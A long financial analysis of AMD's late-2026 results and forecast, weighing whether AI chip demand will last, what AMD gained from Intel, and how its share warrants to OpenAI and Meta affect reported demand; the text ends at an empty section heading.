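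Nvidia reported on 17 November that its revenue had doubled in a year, but this brought investors no lasting relief. AMD's shares fell 22% between 13 and 27 November. That fall doesn't isolate the immediate reaction to Nvidia's report, because the period is too long and Nvidia had also recently changed its leadership. But eight days after the report, Dittman (2026) wrote in *Stocks Rally Off Lows Despite Inflation and AI Gloom* that "tech is still a mess". AMD's shares fell as low as $370.40 in November, almost a quarter below their price before the forecast, according to EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026).

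Chip stocks recovered again in early December. AMD rose 8.4% on 1 December and the PHLX index gained more than 4%, according to 21世纪经济报道's *美股AI芯片板块普遍上涨，超威半导体涨8.40%* (2026). The index lost 2.59% the next day but was still up 35.9% for the year, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026), so the autumn's falls had reversed only part of a very large rise. On 3 December AMD gained another 7.15%, according to 卢's *美股半导体、存储股大涨！闪迪涨超12%，AMD涨超7%* (2026), and the PHLX index rose about 4%.

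Most of that was gone the next morning. The index fell 7.03% on 4 December and AMD fell as much as 9%, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块集体重挫 SOX指数跌7%* (2026). AMD was trading at $448.31 at 10:43 a.m., according to EconoTimes' *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) reported that investors were asking whether AI companies could earn enough to pay for their infrastructure. They had been asking much the same in October, before AMD reported.

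As the press reported, AMD's forecast cheered investors on the evening of 3 November, but other large AI chip stocks rose only about 2% and had lost that gain by the next day's close. AMD's own gain lasted until 5 November. A month after the report, its shares were 1% higher while the Nasdaq was 2.4% lower. The forecast may have left AMD slightly better off than other technology companies, though Nvidia's troubles could also explain the difference.

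## The case that demand for AI chips is real and will last

AMD attributes its growth to the spread of AI agents, which need far more computing than chatbots. Lisa Su told analysts on 3 November that agents were "quickly becoming the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud", according to Kovar. Wheatley reports that she also said adoption "is just starting" and that AMD expected demand to grow sharply as agents took on more complex work. If Su is right, AMD's record quarter came early in a long rise in demand, and its customers already have work for the chips.

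Su's argument also depends on what customers do with the chips. Demand for inference, which means running a finished model for users, should be steadier than demand from a few laboratories' training plans. An AI developer can postpone training its next model, but it needs computing for inference as long as people use its existing ones. At a Citi conference in September, AMD's managers said inference had been the main source of growth in AI computing over the previous twelve months, according to 杨's Chinese market report, *AMD大涨6%！Helios超额订单回击算力需求见顶论，翻倍上调2030年AI市场规模预期*.

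### Why agents need CPUs as well as accelerators

Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The model, which runs on accelerators, reads the request and produces a first action, such as a command to open a file. A CPU carries out the command and returns the file's contents. The model then writes a correction, and a CPU runs the corrected program to test it. If it doesn't work, the model reads the error message and tries again. A long job can involve hundreds of these rounds.

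A chatbot often needs only one burst of model computation to answer, but an agent needs a CPU throughout the job, along with memory and storage for its files and unfinished work. Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September, handles email, books travel and keeps working after the user closes the app, according to *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试* (孙, 2026). *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作* (杨, 2026) reports that AMD's EPYC processors run Muse's dedicated computing environment.

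Wheatley writes that agents run much more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs. That is true of the work around the model, but large models still run on accelerators. According to a July announcement from AMD, which appeared in Chinese as 台灣產經新聞網's *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來* (2026), GPUs remain central to training and inference, while CPUs coordinate agents, run tools and code, and manage data.

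Agents also work in parallel. While one waits for a test to finish, an accelerator can compute the next step for another. To keep expensive accelerators busy, a data center has to run many agents at once, with enough CPUs for all of them. AMD recently introduced a rack design for this purpose called Helion. A Helion rack can hold 144 Venice processors and no accelerators, and run nearly 74,000 threads, or separate sequences of instructions, at the same time. A Helios rack has 72 accelerators and only 18 Venice processors, according to 杨 (2026), in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*.

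Even without agents, accelerators need a CPU as a host processor, or head node, to prepare data and assign them work. OpenAI chose Turin, the EPYC generation before Venice, as the host for its first custom accelerators. AMD can therefore sell CPUs even to customers who prefer someone else's accelerators.

AMD's server sales fit this account. Millward (2026) reports in *AMD Q2 Earnings* that sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each grew by more than 70% in the second quarter. They more than doubled in the third. Higher prices explain only part of the second-quarter growth, because the number of chips sold rose faster than their average price. AMD took some of the sales from Intel.

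Agents probably account for less of this growth than Su's phrase "killer app" implies. In August she told analysts that agents were the fastest-growing part of the server CPU market but still the smallest, and that she expected them to become the largest within three to five years. On the November call she said agents had contributed significantly to growth. But a good deal of the demand must still have come from head nodes and from databases, websites and other ordinary computing, so AMD's claim about agents is mostly a forecast.

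Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse in about six weeks, and that roughly a quarter of them used it every day. He also said Meta had not launched Muse worldwide partly because it uses so much computing. This is good evidence for AMD, because a large customer has a popular product and too little capacity to offer it everywhere.

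But Meta expects the computing cost of each unit of service to fall to less than a tenth of its current level within a year. It plans to achieve this with more efficient models and by using computing capacity that would otherwise be idle at quiet times. The machines that now serve 10 million people could then serve 100 million, so use of Muse would have to grow more than tenfold before Meta needed more chips for it. That is possible, since Meta's services have billions of users and people may give agents longer jobs as the agents improve. Still, chip sales could grow much more slowly than the number of people using agents.

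### The first Helios racks

AMD said in July that Helios was in full production and that it planned to start shipping by the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). It appears to have kept to that schedule, since Su said on 3 November that the five customers with the first racks, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, were running their latest models and workloads on them with very strong performance.

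Reuters described Meta's progress more modestly, reporting that the company was testing initial systems, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*. The two descriptions are compatible, because customers test a new machine by running real models on it. AMD itself had used both in an announcement on 27 October. Su said that Helios was "now running at Meta", and AMD said that Meta had installed the first systems and was testing them, according to Dina (2026), in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*.

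EconoTimes' *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (2026) reports that AMD expected a broader deployment at Meta "in the near future" but gave no date or number of systems. Meta plans to use a custom version of the accelerator, so the racks it was testing in October may differ from those it buys in bulk.

Engineers from AMD and Microsoft have been preparing Helios for inference on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to AMD's newsroom. ChannelWise reported that OpenAI had expected to start bringing Helios online in the fourth quarter of 2026 and to speed up the rollout through 2027. If OpenAI's first racks were already working on 3 November, it was on schedule.

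The first racks therefore show that Helios works well enough for five demanding customers to run their own models on it. Helios is AMD's first complete rack, and a serious design fault could have delayed everything that followed. But Su's statement would be true even if those customers were running only a handful of test racks. To meet its fourth-quarter forecast, AMD needs accelerator sales to rise by well over $1 billion in three months, and most of that increase has to come from racks that customers had not yet put to work. Su expected Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and other manufacturers to begin shipping systems during the quarter.

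### Customers' plans for 2027

东方财富网 reports that customers enlarged their plans for both EPYC and Instinct between August and November, which led AMD to raise its 2027 targets. This is the best evidence that demand will continue beyond December. Plans for Helios had already grown by September, when its main customers, Meta and two AI laboratories that AMD didn't name, were all forecasting needs above their original agreements. The headline of the Chinese market report on the Citi conference describes these as extra orders, but the text says the customers had submitted demand forecasts. Lowering a forecast usually costs a customer less than cancelling an order, so these figures are weaker evidence than the headline suggests.

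AI chips were also in short supply. Su visited Taiwan in October to meet the chip manufacturer TSMC and other suppliers, and she told analysts that AMD had secured components for much higher output. While demand exceeds supply, AMD has some protection if a single customer changes its plans, because it can offer the chips to someone else.

AMD had also increased its inventories to $11.5 billion, mainly to prepare for data-center sales. That spending makes Su's confidence more credible, although AMD would suffer badly if the sales didn't happen.

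Accelerators need a building with enough electricity and cooling, so AMD and its customers plan the chips and the site together. AMD says that it and Meta have to make decisions about power, cooling and networking before the hardware has passed its final tests. A customer that has prepared a site for Helios racks would lose time and money by changing its mind. This makes orders for complete racks firmer than orders for separate chips, at least once construction is well under way.

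### Whether 3 gigawatts would be enough

Companies often measure large AI data centers by the electricity they need, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The analyst who asked Su about customers' money and land gave the figure of roughly 3 gigawatts for 2027. Su accepted the premise, but Kovar's account of her answer doesn't include the figure, so it is a rough number, not a formal AMD target.

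Meta's agreement with AMD gives a way to convert gigawatts into revenue. According to AMD (2026), the agreement covers 6 gigawatts over several generations of Instinct chips, and shipments for the first gigawatt start in the second half of 2026. Meta's $60 billion limit for the chips works out to about $10 billion per gigawatt, so 3 gigawatts would bring in about $30 billion.

AMD needs more than that from accelerators to meet its 2027 targets, which imply at least $75 billion of data-center revenue. Server CPUs will probably supply about half of the segment's $33 billion to $34 billion in 2026, since they brought in more than accelerators until the third quarter and AMD expects them to bring in less in the fourth. If server CPU revenue doubles to about $33.5 billion in 2027, accelerators and racks would have to bring in about $41.5 billion, or nearly $14 billion for each of the 3 gigawatts.

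| | 2027 revenue |
|---|---|
| Data-center revenue implied by AMD's targets | at least $75 billion |
| Server CPUs, if they double from half of the 2026 total | about $33.5 billion |
| Left for accelerators and racks | about $41.5 billion |
| 3 gigawatts at $10 billion each | about $30 billion |
| Shortfall | about $11.5 billion |

Several things could explain the gap. The $60 billion covers chips, but AMD may also be paid for the networking and other equipment in a Helios rack. AMD also sells accelerators outside these very large sites, such as to LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer due in the second half of 2027. And it can receive revenue in late 2027 for chips that customers will switch on in 2028.

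Three gigawatts is about the right size for the target, but would fall short of it at the only price that can be worked out from the Meta agreement. AMD would need to earn about 40% more per gigawatt or sell a lot of accelerators elsewhere. AMD also expects to grow fast, since 3 gigawatts in one year is half of what Meta agreed to buy over five years.

### AMD's estimates for 2030

In August AMD estimated that the market for data-center accelerators would grow by more than 55% a year to about $1.4 trillion in 2030, and the server CPU market by more than 50% a year to about $220 billion. Together these make up about $1.6 trillion of an AI computing market that Su said would approach $2 trillion. If AMD measures growth from 2025, its rates imply that the accelerator market would grow about ninefold by 2030, from at most about $156 billion, and the server CPU market between sevenfold and eightfold,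 from at most $29 billion.

AMD had doubled its estimate of the whole market in 2030 from about $1 trillion. Su said in August that the data-center opportunity was growing far faster than AMD had projected "just six months ago".

These estimates shouldn't count as separate evidence of lasting demand. AMD bases them partly on what its customers say they will buy, so they rise when customers plan to buy more. AMD also benefits when investors believe its market is enormous.

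### Cancelled plans and excess orders

AMD's dependence on a few buyers is the most obvious weakness in its case. If Meta's entire first gigawatt were due in 2027 but slipped by a year, AMD would lose about $10 billion of revenue in 2027 at the price worked out above, and its growth that year would be about 60% instead of 80%. Other customers might take some of the chips while supply was short, but they would need sites ready for them. Those customers might also have cut their own plans for the same reason as Meta, especially if all of them were finding it harder to pay.

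A shortage can also make demand look larger than it is. When a supplier can't fill every order, a buyer that needs 100 chips and expects to receive half of what it orders has a reason to order 200, or 100 from each of two suppliers. Orders then total twice the real demand, and suppliers may expand to meet them. Once supply improves, buyers cancel the extra orders or stop buying until they have used up their stocks.

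AMD has been through something similar with PC processors. PC makers and distributors built up stocks during the pandemic chip shortage, when demand for computers was high. Demand then fell, and in 2022 they cut their purchases to use up what they had. AMD had forecast about $6.7 billion of revenue for the third quarter of that year, but only about two months later it warned investors of a shortfall, and revenue came to about $5.6 billion. Its PC chip revenue fell 40% from a year earlier. Weak consumer demand caused part of that drop, and the excess stocks made it steeper.

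Su says AMD knows which data center each accelerator is going to, which is a good answer to the fear that customers are stockpiling. PC makers could keep spare processors in a warehouse, but few customers would want to store expensive racks that will soon have newer competitors. If AMD has checked that each site will have power and cooling in time, most of the planned deployments are probably not duplicate orders.

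Knowing the site doesn't guarantee the sale, however, because a customer could still delay the building, lose its permission to build or install another company's accelerators there. Su's answer was also about GPUs, whereas AMD expects server CPUs to bring in about $33 billion in 2027. Server CPUs are much easier to store and to order twice, particularly while Intel is short of Xeon chips. The best evidence against CPU hoarding is that sales of EPYC servers to their final business customers set a record in the third quarter, so those servers had at least left the distributors' warehouses. For cloud companies, which buy for their own data centers, AMD offered only Su's statement that they had deployed substantial volumes.

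## The case that AMD's growth says little about AI spending as a whole

A company's sales can surge in a flat market if it takes customers from its rivals. AMD was in a good position to do that in late 2026 because Intel could not make enough server CPUs, and AMD's most important new products, the Venice CPU and the MI455X accelerator, began shipping in the third quarter. On this reading, investors could learn little from the 3 November forecast about whether AMD's customers' total spending would last.

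Some of AMD's new business clearly fits this case. Kovar reports that AMD won dozens of first-time corporate customers for its servers in the third quarter, in financial services, communications, retail and healthcare. Lisa Su said early demand for Venice was the strongest for any new EPYC generation, and server makers have committed to more than 240 Venice designs, 20% more than for its predecessor. A bank that replaces its Intel servers with AMD ones adds to AMD's revenue even if it spends no more on computing than before.

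AMD is also much smaller than Nvidia. To meet its fourth-quarter forecast, AMD needs roughly $3.6 billion more data-center revenue than in the third quarter. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, so AMD could get all of that growth by taking about 3% of Nvidia's sales, even if total spending stayed the same. Software written for Nvidia's chips used to keep many customers from leaving, but switching has become easier. Su told analysts that one Anthropic engineer, working with the company's model Claude, got Anthropic's latest model running on AMD's previous generation of accelerators in a weekend, according to 东方财富网.

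### AMD's share of the server CPU market

Mercury Research, which tracks processor shipments, put AMD's share of server CPU units at 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026 (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*). A year earlier it was 27.8%. AMD's share of revenue is higher because its chips sell for more on average. Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* put it at 46.2% in the first quarter. The earlier figures in the table come from HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share* and *AMD gained more ground*.

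| | AMD's share of server CPU units | AMD's share of server CPU revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 25.7% | 36.4% |
| Q3 2025 | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Q4 2025 | 28.8% | 41.3% |
| Q1 2026 | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 35.5% | |

Mercury compares only x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. It leaves out the Arm-based chips that Amazon, Google and others design for their own data centers, so AMD's share of all server CPUs is lower than Mercury's figure.

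The server CPU market also grew, with shipments up 20% in the year to the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*, which also used Mercury's data. If AMD had kept its 27.8% share, its unit sales would have risen 20%. Because its share rose to 35.5%, they rose about 53%. The larger market therefore explains a little under two-fifths of AMD's unit growth, and AMD's larger share explains the rest.

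Other data change this estimate somewhat. Peddie (2026), in *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined*, counted 8.13 million server CPUs in the quarter, up 23% from 6.59 million, and gave AMD 34.1% of them. Combined with the same year-earlier share, those figures raise the market's part to about 46%. The year-earlier share may be slightly too low. HotHardware's two articles give different figures for the last quarter of 2025, 28.8% and 30%, and the higher figure excludes chips for connected devices.

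By Mercury's figures, Intel sold about 7% more server CPUs than a year earlier, while AMD took about three-quarters of the market's growth. The first quarter of 2026 fits better with the idea that sales moved from Intel to AMD. Intel's server shipments were roughly unchanged from a year earlier, so AMD took nearly all of the growth.

AMD's server revenue more than doubled in a year while its unit sales rose by about half, so its average revenue per chip must have risen by at least 30%. Customers were buying more expensive models, and Peddie notes that demand still exceeded supply, which usually lets a supplier charge more. Intel benefited from the same conditions.

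AMD's market share gives an estimate of how much of its extra server revenue came from a larger market. If its server revenue exactly doubled and its share was still 46.2% in the third quarter, the whole market grew by about 71%. AMD says it gained revenue share during the quarter. If its share reached 50%, the market grew by 58%. Intel's data-center revenue rose 78%, after a 59% rise in the second quarter that Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*, described as a record. If Intel's server CPU revenue also rose 78%, the market grew by about 87%. That is probably too high, because it would put AMD's share at only 42%, below its first-quarter level.

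If AMD's market share had not changed, its server revenue would have grown by between 58% and 87%. It actually grew by a little over 100%, so well over half of the growth came from customers spending more on server CPUs in general. AMD also took a good deal of business from Intel.

### Overtaking Intel

AMD's forecast would put it ahead of Intel in quarterly revenue for the first time, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. Intel was about $3.1 billion ahead in the third quarter. AMD would be $1.5 billion ahead in the fourth at the midpoints of the two companies' forecasts. AMD's expected growth accounts for $3.6 billion of that $4.6 billion swing, and Intel's expected decline accounts for the other $1 billion.

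Intel's lead had come from PC chips, where it sold $8.1 billion in the third quarter against AMD's $2.95 billion. AMD was already ahead in data centers, with $8.55 billion to Intel's $7.3 billion, and had been narrowly ahead a year earlier. If PC demand had held up and Intel had expected to repeat its third-quarter revenue of $16.5 billion, the bottom of AMD's forecast range would only have matched it. Passing Intel is a milestone for AMD, but expensive memory and a weak PC market helped bring it about, so it is a poor measure of AI spending.

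### The size of the surprise

AMD's forecast was about $0.77 billion above the consensus that Reuters cited. According to figures Fortune reported in October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, or roughly $185 billion a quarter. The difference between AMD's forecast and the consensus was about 0.4% of that quarterly amount.

The comparison is loose because capital spending also pays for land, buildings and power equipment, and AMD has customers outside these four companies. But even if only half of the $185 billion went to computing hardware, the surprise would be about 0.8% of that half. AMD's forecast had a margin of error of about $0.5 billion either way.

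AMD could therefore have beaten the consensus by the same amount while total spending was falling. If the four companies cut their budgets by 5%, they would spend about $9 billion less in a quarter, which is 12 times AMD's margin over the consensus. AMD would need only a slightly larger share of the remaining spending to achieve the same result.

AMD's targets for 2027 barely change the amounts involved. Analysts already expected its revenue to grow by about 77%, so growth of 80% would add about $1.6 billion over the whole year. AMD's target was "more than" 80%, so the increase could be larger, but AMD did not say by how much.

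Investors also had more direct evidence about capital spending from Alphabet and Amazon, which had both reported in the week before AMD did. Amazon had kept to its spending plan for the year. AMD had only a small share of the market, so its forecast could add little to what its largest potential customers had just disclosed.

### Whether AMD's rivals grew too

If AMD had grown mainly at its rivals' expense, their data-center sales should have fallen, or at least grown much more slowly. Nvidia's results, published two weeks after AMD's, are the most important test. Its revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua. The table compares Nvidia with the data-center businesses of AMD and Intel. Nvidia's quarter ended about a month later than theirs, and its figure includes a small amount of revenue from outside data centers. The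 year-earlier figures for Nvidia and Intel are calculated from their growth rates.

| | Latest quarter | Year earlier | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, all revenue | $115.8 billion | about $57 billion | +103% |
| AMD, data center | $8.55 billion | $4.3 billion | +97% |
| Intel, data center and AI | $7.3 billion | about $4.1 billion | +78% |
| Together | about $132 billion | about $65 billion | +101% |

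AMD supplied about 6.5% of the combined total in both years. Intel and Nvidia's combined sales grew about as fast as AMD's, so AMD's 97% growth was less exceptional than it looked on 3 November. AMD gained on Intel in CPUs, but its accelerator sales grew by less than 97%. Nvidia's sales, which are mostly accelerators and the equipment around them, roughly doubled, so AMD's accelerator sales probably grew a little more slowly than Nvidia's.

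AMD's growth up to September did not come from sales lost by its two main rivals. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by about $59 billion over the year, 14 times the increase in AMD's data-center segment. Nvidia also kept $65.3 billion, or 56%, of its revenue as net income, which gives no sign that competition from AMD was forcing it to cut prices.

AMD may still have taken some sales from Nvidia. But AI chips were scarce, and a customer that buys from AMD because Nvidia has sold out adds to total spending.

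AMD's forecast is stronger evidence than its results that the news was mostly about AMD. The forecast implies that data-center revenue will grow by about 42% in one quarter, while revenue that doubles in a year grows by about 19% a quarter. If the three companies' combined sales keep rising at last year's pace, market growth would account for about $1.6 billion of AMD's fourth-quarter increase. AMD would have to grow faster than the market to add the other $2 billion.

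New products are the most likely source of that $2 billion. The third quarter included only the first shipments of Venice and the MI455X, and the fourth is the first full quarter in which AMD can sell both. Blackwood quotes Su as expecting growth to accelerate "as we scale Helios and Venice production". A manufacturer increasing production of a new machine can grow very quickly for a few quarters, whether or not its customers' total budgets are growing, as long as they have set aside money for that machine.

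AMD's forecast is a weak guide to the direction of AI spending because more than half of the growth it implies would be specific to AMD. AI spending was nevertheless rising fast, and investors got much better evidence of that two weeks later from a company with more than eight times AMD's revenue.

### Many suppliers with the same customers

Sales growth at Nvidia, AMD and Intel is weaker evidence of a broad rise in AI spending than it seems, because the three companies sell largely to the same few buyers. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI use chips from both Nvidia and AMD, and a data center full of Nvidia's accelerators may still need Intel's or AMD's CPUs. A budget increase at Meta alone can therefore raise sales at several suppliers.

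A supplier's revenue also reflects decisions customers made months earlier, when they were planning their sites. If hyperscalers had begun to doubt their plans in October, Nvidia and AMD could still have reported excellent quarters in November. A cut in spending would probably appear first in the customers' own budgets or in the suppliers' forecasts for later quarters.

Even a forecast that proved correct would establish only that customers had gone on buying, whether or not the chips earned back their cost.

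Internet equipment makers such as Cisco, Nortel and Juniper also grew rapidly together in 2000, largely because telephone companies and internet start-ups were building networks at the same time. Cisco's revenue for the three months to January 2001 was about 55% higher than a year earlier. It fell 30% from that level in the next three months, and Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory it no longer expected to sell.

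## The case that AMD's own shares and cash support its sales

AMD has promised OpenAI and Meta up to 160 million of its shares each if they buy enough of its accelerators, and in late October 2026 it agreed to invest $1 billion in Meta. Critics call such arrangements circular financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money, credit or shares, the customer uses them to buy the supplier's products, and the supplier reports the purchases as demand. Investors who look only at the sales may overestimate what customers would pay for AI computing with their own money.

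How much this support weakens AMD's sales as evidence of demand depends on how much of the price AMD gives back. Giving back 5% is an ordinary discount, but if a supplier gives back the full price, its revenue is worthless as evidence of demand. AMD's deals are somewhere in between, and because AMD gives shares, the size of the discount changes with its share price.

### How OpenAI and Meta earn their shares

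A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. AMD set that price at one cent a share, so OpenAI could buy all 160 million shares for $1.6 million. AMD disclosed OpenAI's terms in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the American securities regulator, and Meta's terms, which are nearly the same, in its *Form 8-K* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the warrant | 5 October 2025 | 23 February 2026 |
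| Shares on offer | up to 160 million | up to 160 million |
| Purchases needed to earn them all | 6 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts |
| Binding purchase | first gigawatt | first gigawatt |
| When the first shares vest | after delivery of the first gigawatt | on shipment of the first gigawatt |
| AMD share price needed for the last shares | $600 | $600 |
| Expiry | 5 October 2030 | 23 February 2031 |

The customer earns the shares in batches. Each batch vests once the customer has bought enough accelerators and AMD's share price has reached a target. Lisa Su told investors that the targets for OpenAI rise with each batch, according to Futuriom's *AMD Expands Market With OpenAI Deal* (2025). After a batch vests, the customer must still meet certain technical and commercial conditions before it can collect the shares. AMD redacted the detailed schedule in the OpenAI warrant, so outsiders don't know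 how many shares OpenAI earns per gigawatt.

Chip purchases by approved third parties count toward the warrant's vesting, as OpenAI's own do, so a cloud company could buy the racks and rent them to OpenAI. If OpenAI stops after the first gigawatt, AMD cancels the unvested part of the warrant when it expires.

Each warrant is for new shares equal to nearly 10% of AMD's existing total, which is about 1.66 billion based on its third-quarter earnings per share. Meta would own about 9% of the enlarged company if it earned its full allotment. If OpenAI did too, the two would together own about 16%.

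AMD described the OpenAI warrant as a way to align the two companies' interests. But in the legal text, AMD says the shares helped to win the order, calling them "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement. The two companies also agree to treat the shares as a sales discount for tax purposes.

### What the shares are worth compared with the chips

AMD's shares traded at about $484 just before the November report, which made 160 million shares worth about $77 billion. A year earlier, AMD had told analysts that the OpenAI deal could bring in well over $100 billion of revenue, according to a summary of the call by the software company VectorShift. That was at least three times what Wall Street then expected AMD to sell in all of 2025.

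Estimates for the Meta deal vary more. The commonly cited $60 billion equals $10 billion per gigawatt. Fortune (2026) put the deal's potential value at more than $100 billion, or about $17 billion per gigawatt. Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, expected "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", according to the financial site MarketBeat. Hu is unlikely to have described exactly $10 billion that way, so the higher estimate is probably closer.

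The higher price also makes AMD's 2027 targets look more achievable. At $17 billion per gigawatt, the 3 gigawatts planned for that year would bring in about $50 billion, more than the roughly $41.5 billion AMD needs from accelerators and racks.

The next table compares the full 160 million shares with several possible revenues from 6 gigawatts. The $150 billion row is only an illustration of what "well over" $100 billion might mean.

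| Revenue from 6 gigawatts | Shares at $165 (worth $26 billion) | Shares at $484 (worth $77 billion) | Shares at $600 (worth $96 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 44% | 129% | 160% |
| $100 billion | 26% | 77% | 96% |
| $150 billion | 18% | 52% | 64% |

AMD's shares cost about $165 just before it announced the OpenAI deal. At that price, the two companies were negotiating a discount of at most about a quarter, and probably much less, because OpenAI could collect the last shares only if AMD's price more than tripled. Thirteen months later, the price had nearly tripled. Because AMD had promised a number of shares rather than a sum of money, the discount had grown from moderate to very large.

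OpenAI may never collect $77 billion in AMD shares. To do so, it has to buy 6 gigawatts of accelerators by October 2030, and it has committed to buying only one. The last batch of shares also vests only if AMD's stock reaches $600. The stock traded above that level in early October 2026, but the vesting schedule is redacted, so it is unclear whether a price reached before the chips are bought would count. If it doesn't, the shares can't all vest with the stock at $484, and OpenAI would end up with either fewer shares or more valuable ones.

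The shares could matter most for the gigawatts that OpenAI has not yet agreed to buy. If each gigawatt earned OpenAI one-sixth of the shares, or about 27 million, those shares would be worth about $13 billion at $484 each. The chips for a gigawatt cost about $17 billion, so OpenAI would pay roughly $4 billion net and would have reason to buy them even if the computing were worth only $5 billion to it. Investors could learn very little about the value of AI computing from such a purchase.

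OpenAI could also sell its first batch of shares and spend the money on the second gigawatt, because the shares are freely tradeable within the limits of securities law. This part of the deal most deserves to be called circular. OpenAI can't pay for the first gigawatt this way, because it receives the shares only after AMD has delivered the chips.

### Investments in customers and loan guarantees

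Cash supports sales more directly than a warrant does, but AMD has given much less of it. At $17 billion per gigawatt, its $1 billion investment in Meta would pay for about 60 megawatts of accelerators, or 1% of what Meta plans to buy, and Meta could afford the chips without AMD's money.

AMD also committed $250 million to Nutanix, which makes software for running corporate data centers. According to a headline linked from Kovar's report on the third quarter, the money is meant to speed up infrastructure for AI agents in businesses. Nutanix matters to AMD mainly because its software runs on other companies' servers, and AMD wants its chips in those servers.

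In its two filings, AMD describes no loans to OpenAI or Meta and no guarantees of their debts. But The Information reported in February 2026 that AMD had agreed to back a $300 million loan to a smaller customer, the data-center company Crusoe, so that Crusoe could buy AMD's chips. AMD pays nothing under such a guarantee unless the borrower fails to repay, in which case AMD has to cover losses on a loan that paid for its own sales.

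The three commitments total about $1.55 billion. Even if all of that money came back to AMD as chip orders, it would be about 3% of the $52 billion of revenue AMD expects in 2026. The accusation of circular financing therefore depends almost entirely on the warrants.

### How the warrants appear in AMD's accounts

American accounting rules treat shares given to a customer as a price cut. The supplier estimates the warrant's value on the day of the grant, then deducts part of that amount from its revenue each time the customer takes a delivery that counts towards the warrant. Later changes in the share price do not affect revenue.

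This can make a large difference when the share price rises. Suppose AMD valued the OpenAI warrant at $20 billion when granting it, and OpenAI then bought chips with a list price of $100 billion. AMD would report $80 billion of revenue. If the shares were worth $77 billion by the time OpenAI had earned them all, AMD would have given away another $57 billion that never reduced its reported sales.

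Part of that additional cost does appear in profit under the standard rules. AMD records customer warrants as a liability and revalues them every quarter. When its share price rises, the liability grows and AMD records a loss. The third-quarter adjustment was $1.097 billion. It was evidently a loss, because Blackwood mentions it in explaining why standard net income rose only 6% from the second quarter while operating income rose 42%.

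Adjusted profit excludes this loss. Adjusted net income was $1.04 billion higher than the standard figure, a gap that coincidentally matches the warrant loss almost exactly. Adjusted operating income was already $1.09 billion above the standard figure because it excludes items such as share-based pay, and the warrant loss comes on top of that. Something else, perhaps investment gains or a tax benefit, must have added roughly as much to standard profit as the warrants took away.

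AMD has a fair reason for leaving the warrants out of its adjusted figures. The adjustment depends on AMD's share price, so including it would make a good quarter for chip sales look bad just because the shares had risen. But the warrants are also a cost of winning customers, and an investor who reads only the adjusted figures will miss any part of that cost that comes from a rising share price.

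The third-quarter loss is also a poor guide to the eventual cost. If AMD revalued all 320 million shares in full, a rise of only about $3.40 in its share price would produce a $1.1 billion loss, and the shares often move more than that in a morning. The liability therefore probably covers only a small part of the two warrants, and it should grow as OpenAI and Meta receive more chips.

### How much of AMD's growth the warrants can explain

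The warrants explain very little of the record third quarter. Only purchases of Instinct accelerators count toward either warrant, but server CPUs brought in more than half of data-center revenue and grew faster than the rest of the segment. Thousands of companies that hold no AMD warrants buy EPYC servers. AMD says Meta is a lead customer for its Venice processors, but buying them doesn't bring Meta closer to earning its shares. AMD had also only just begun shipping the MI455X accelerator in volume.

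The 2027 targets depend much more on OpenAI and Meta. The two gigawatts of chips they have committed to buy would bring in about $33 billion at the higher price, four-fifths of what AMD needs from accelerators and racks in 2027. Some of those chips will probably ship before or after that year, but a large part of the growth AMD has promised investors would still come from two customers that receive its shares in return.

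AMD's best reply is that the warrants affect which supplier a customer chooses much more than how many chips it buys. Only days before the AMD deal, Meta had agreed to use millions of Nvidia's chips, according to Fortune, apparently without receiving any Nvidia shares, so it was clearly willing to pay for accelerators. AMD, a much smaller supplier whose first complete rack was still unproven, had to offer something extra to get a large part of the business. Meta also pays for its chips mostly with advertising revenue. The argument is weaker for OpenAI, which depends heavily on outside investors.

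AMD also gets more than revenue in return for its shares. Writing about the Meta deal, the research firm ABI Research pointed out that improvements to ROCm, AMD's software for programming its accelerators, would mostly carry over to other customers. If Meta's and OpenAI's engineers help make AMD's chips easier to use, AMD can sell accelerators to companies that get no shares.

The cost falls on AMD's shareholders, whose part of the company would shrink by about 16% if both customers earned all the shares on offer. That would happen only if the share price had reached $600, which would value AMD's existing shares at about $1 trillion, compared with about $270 billion just before the OpenAI deal. Anyone who owned the shares then would have got an excellent bargain. But the shares given to customers act as a discount, which can make demand look stronger than it is even if it is good for AMD.

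### Free cash flow and inventory

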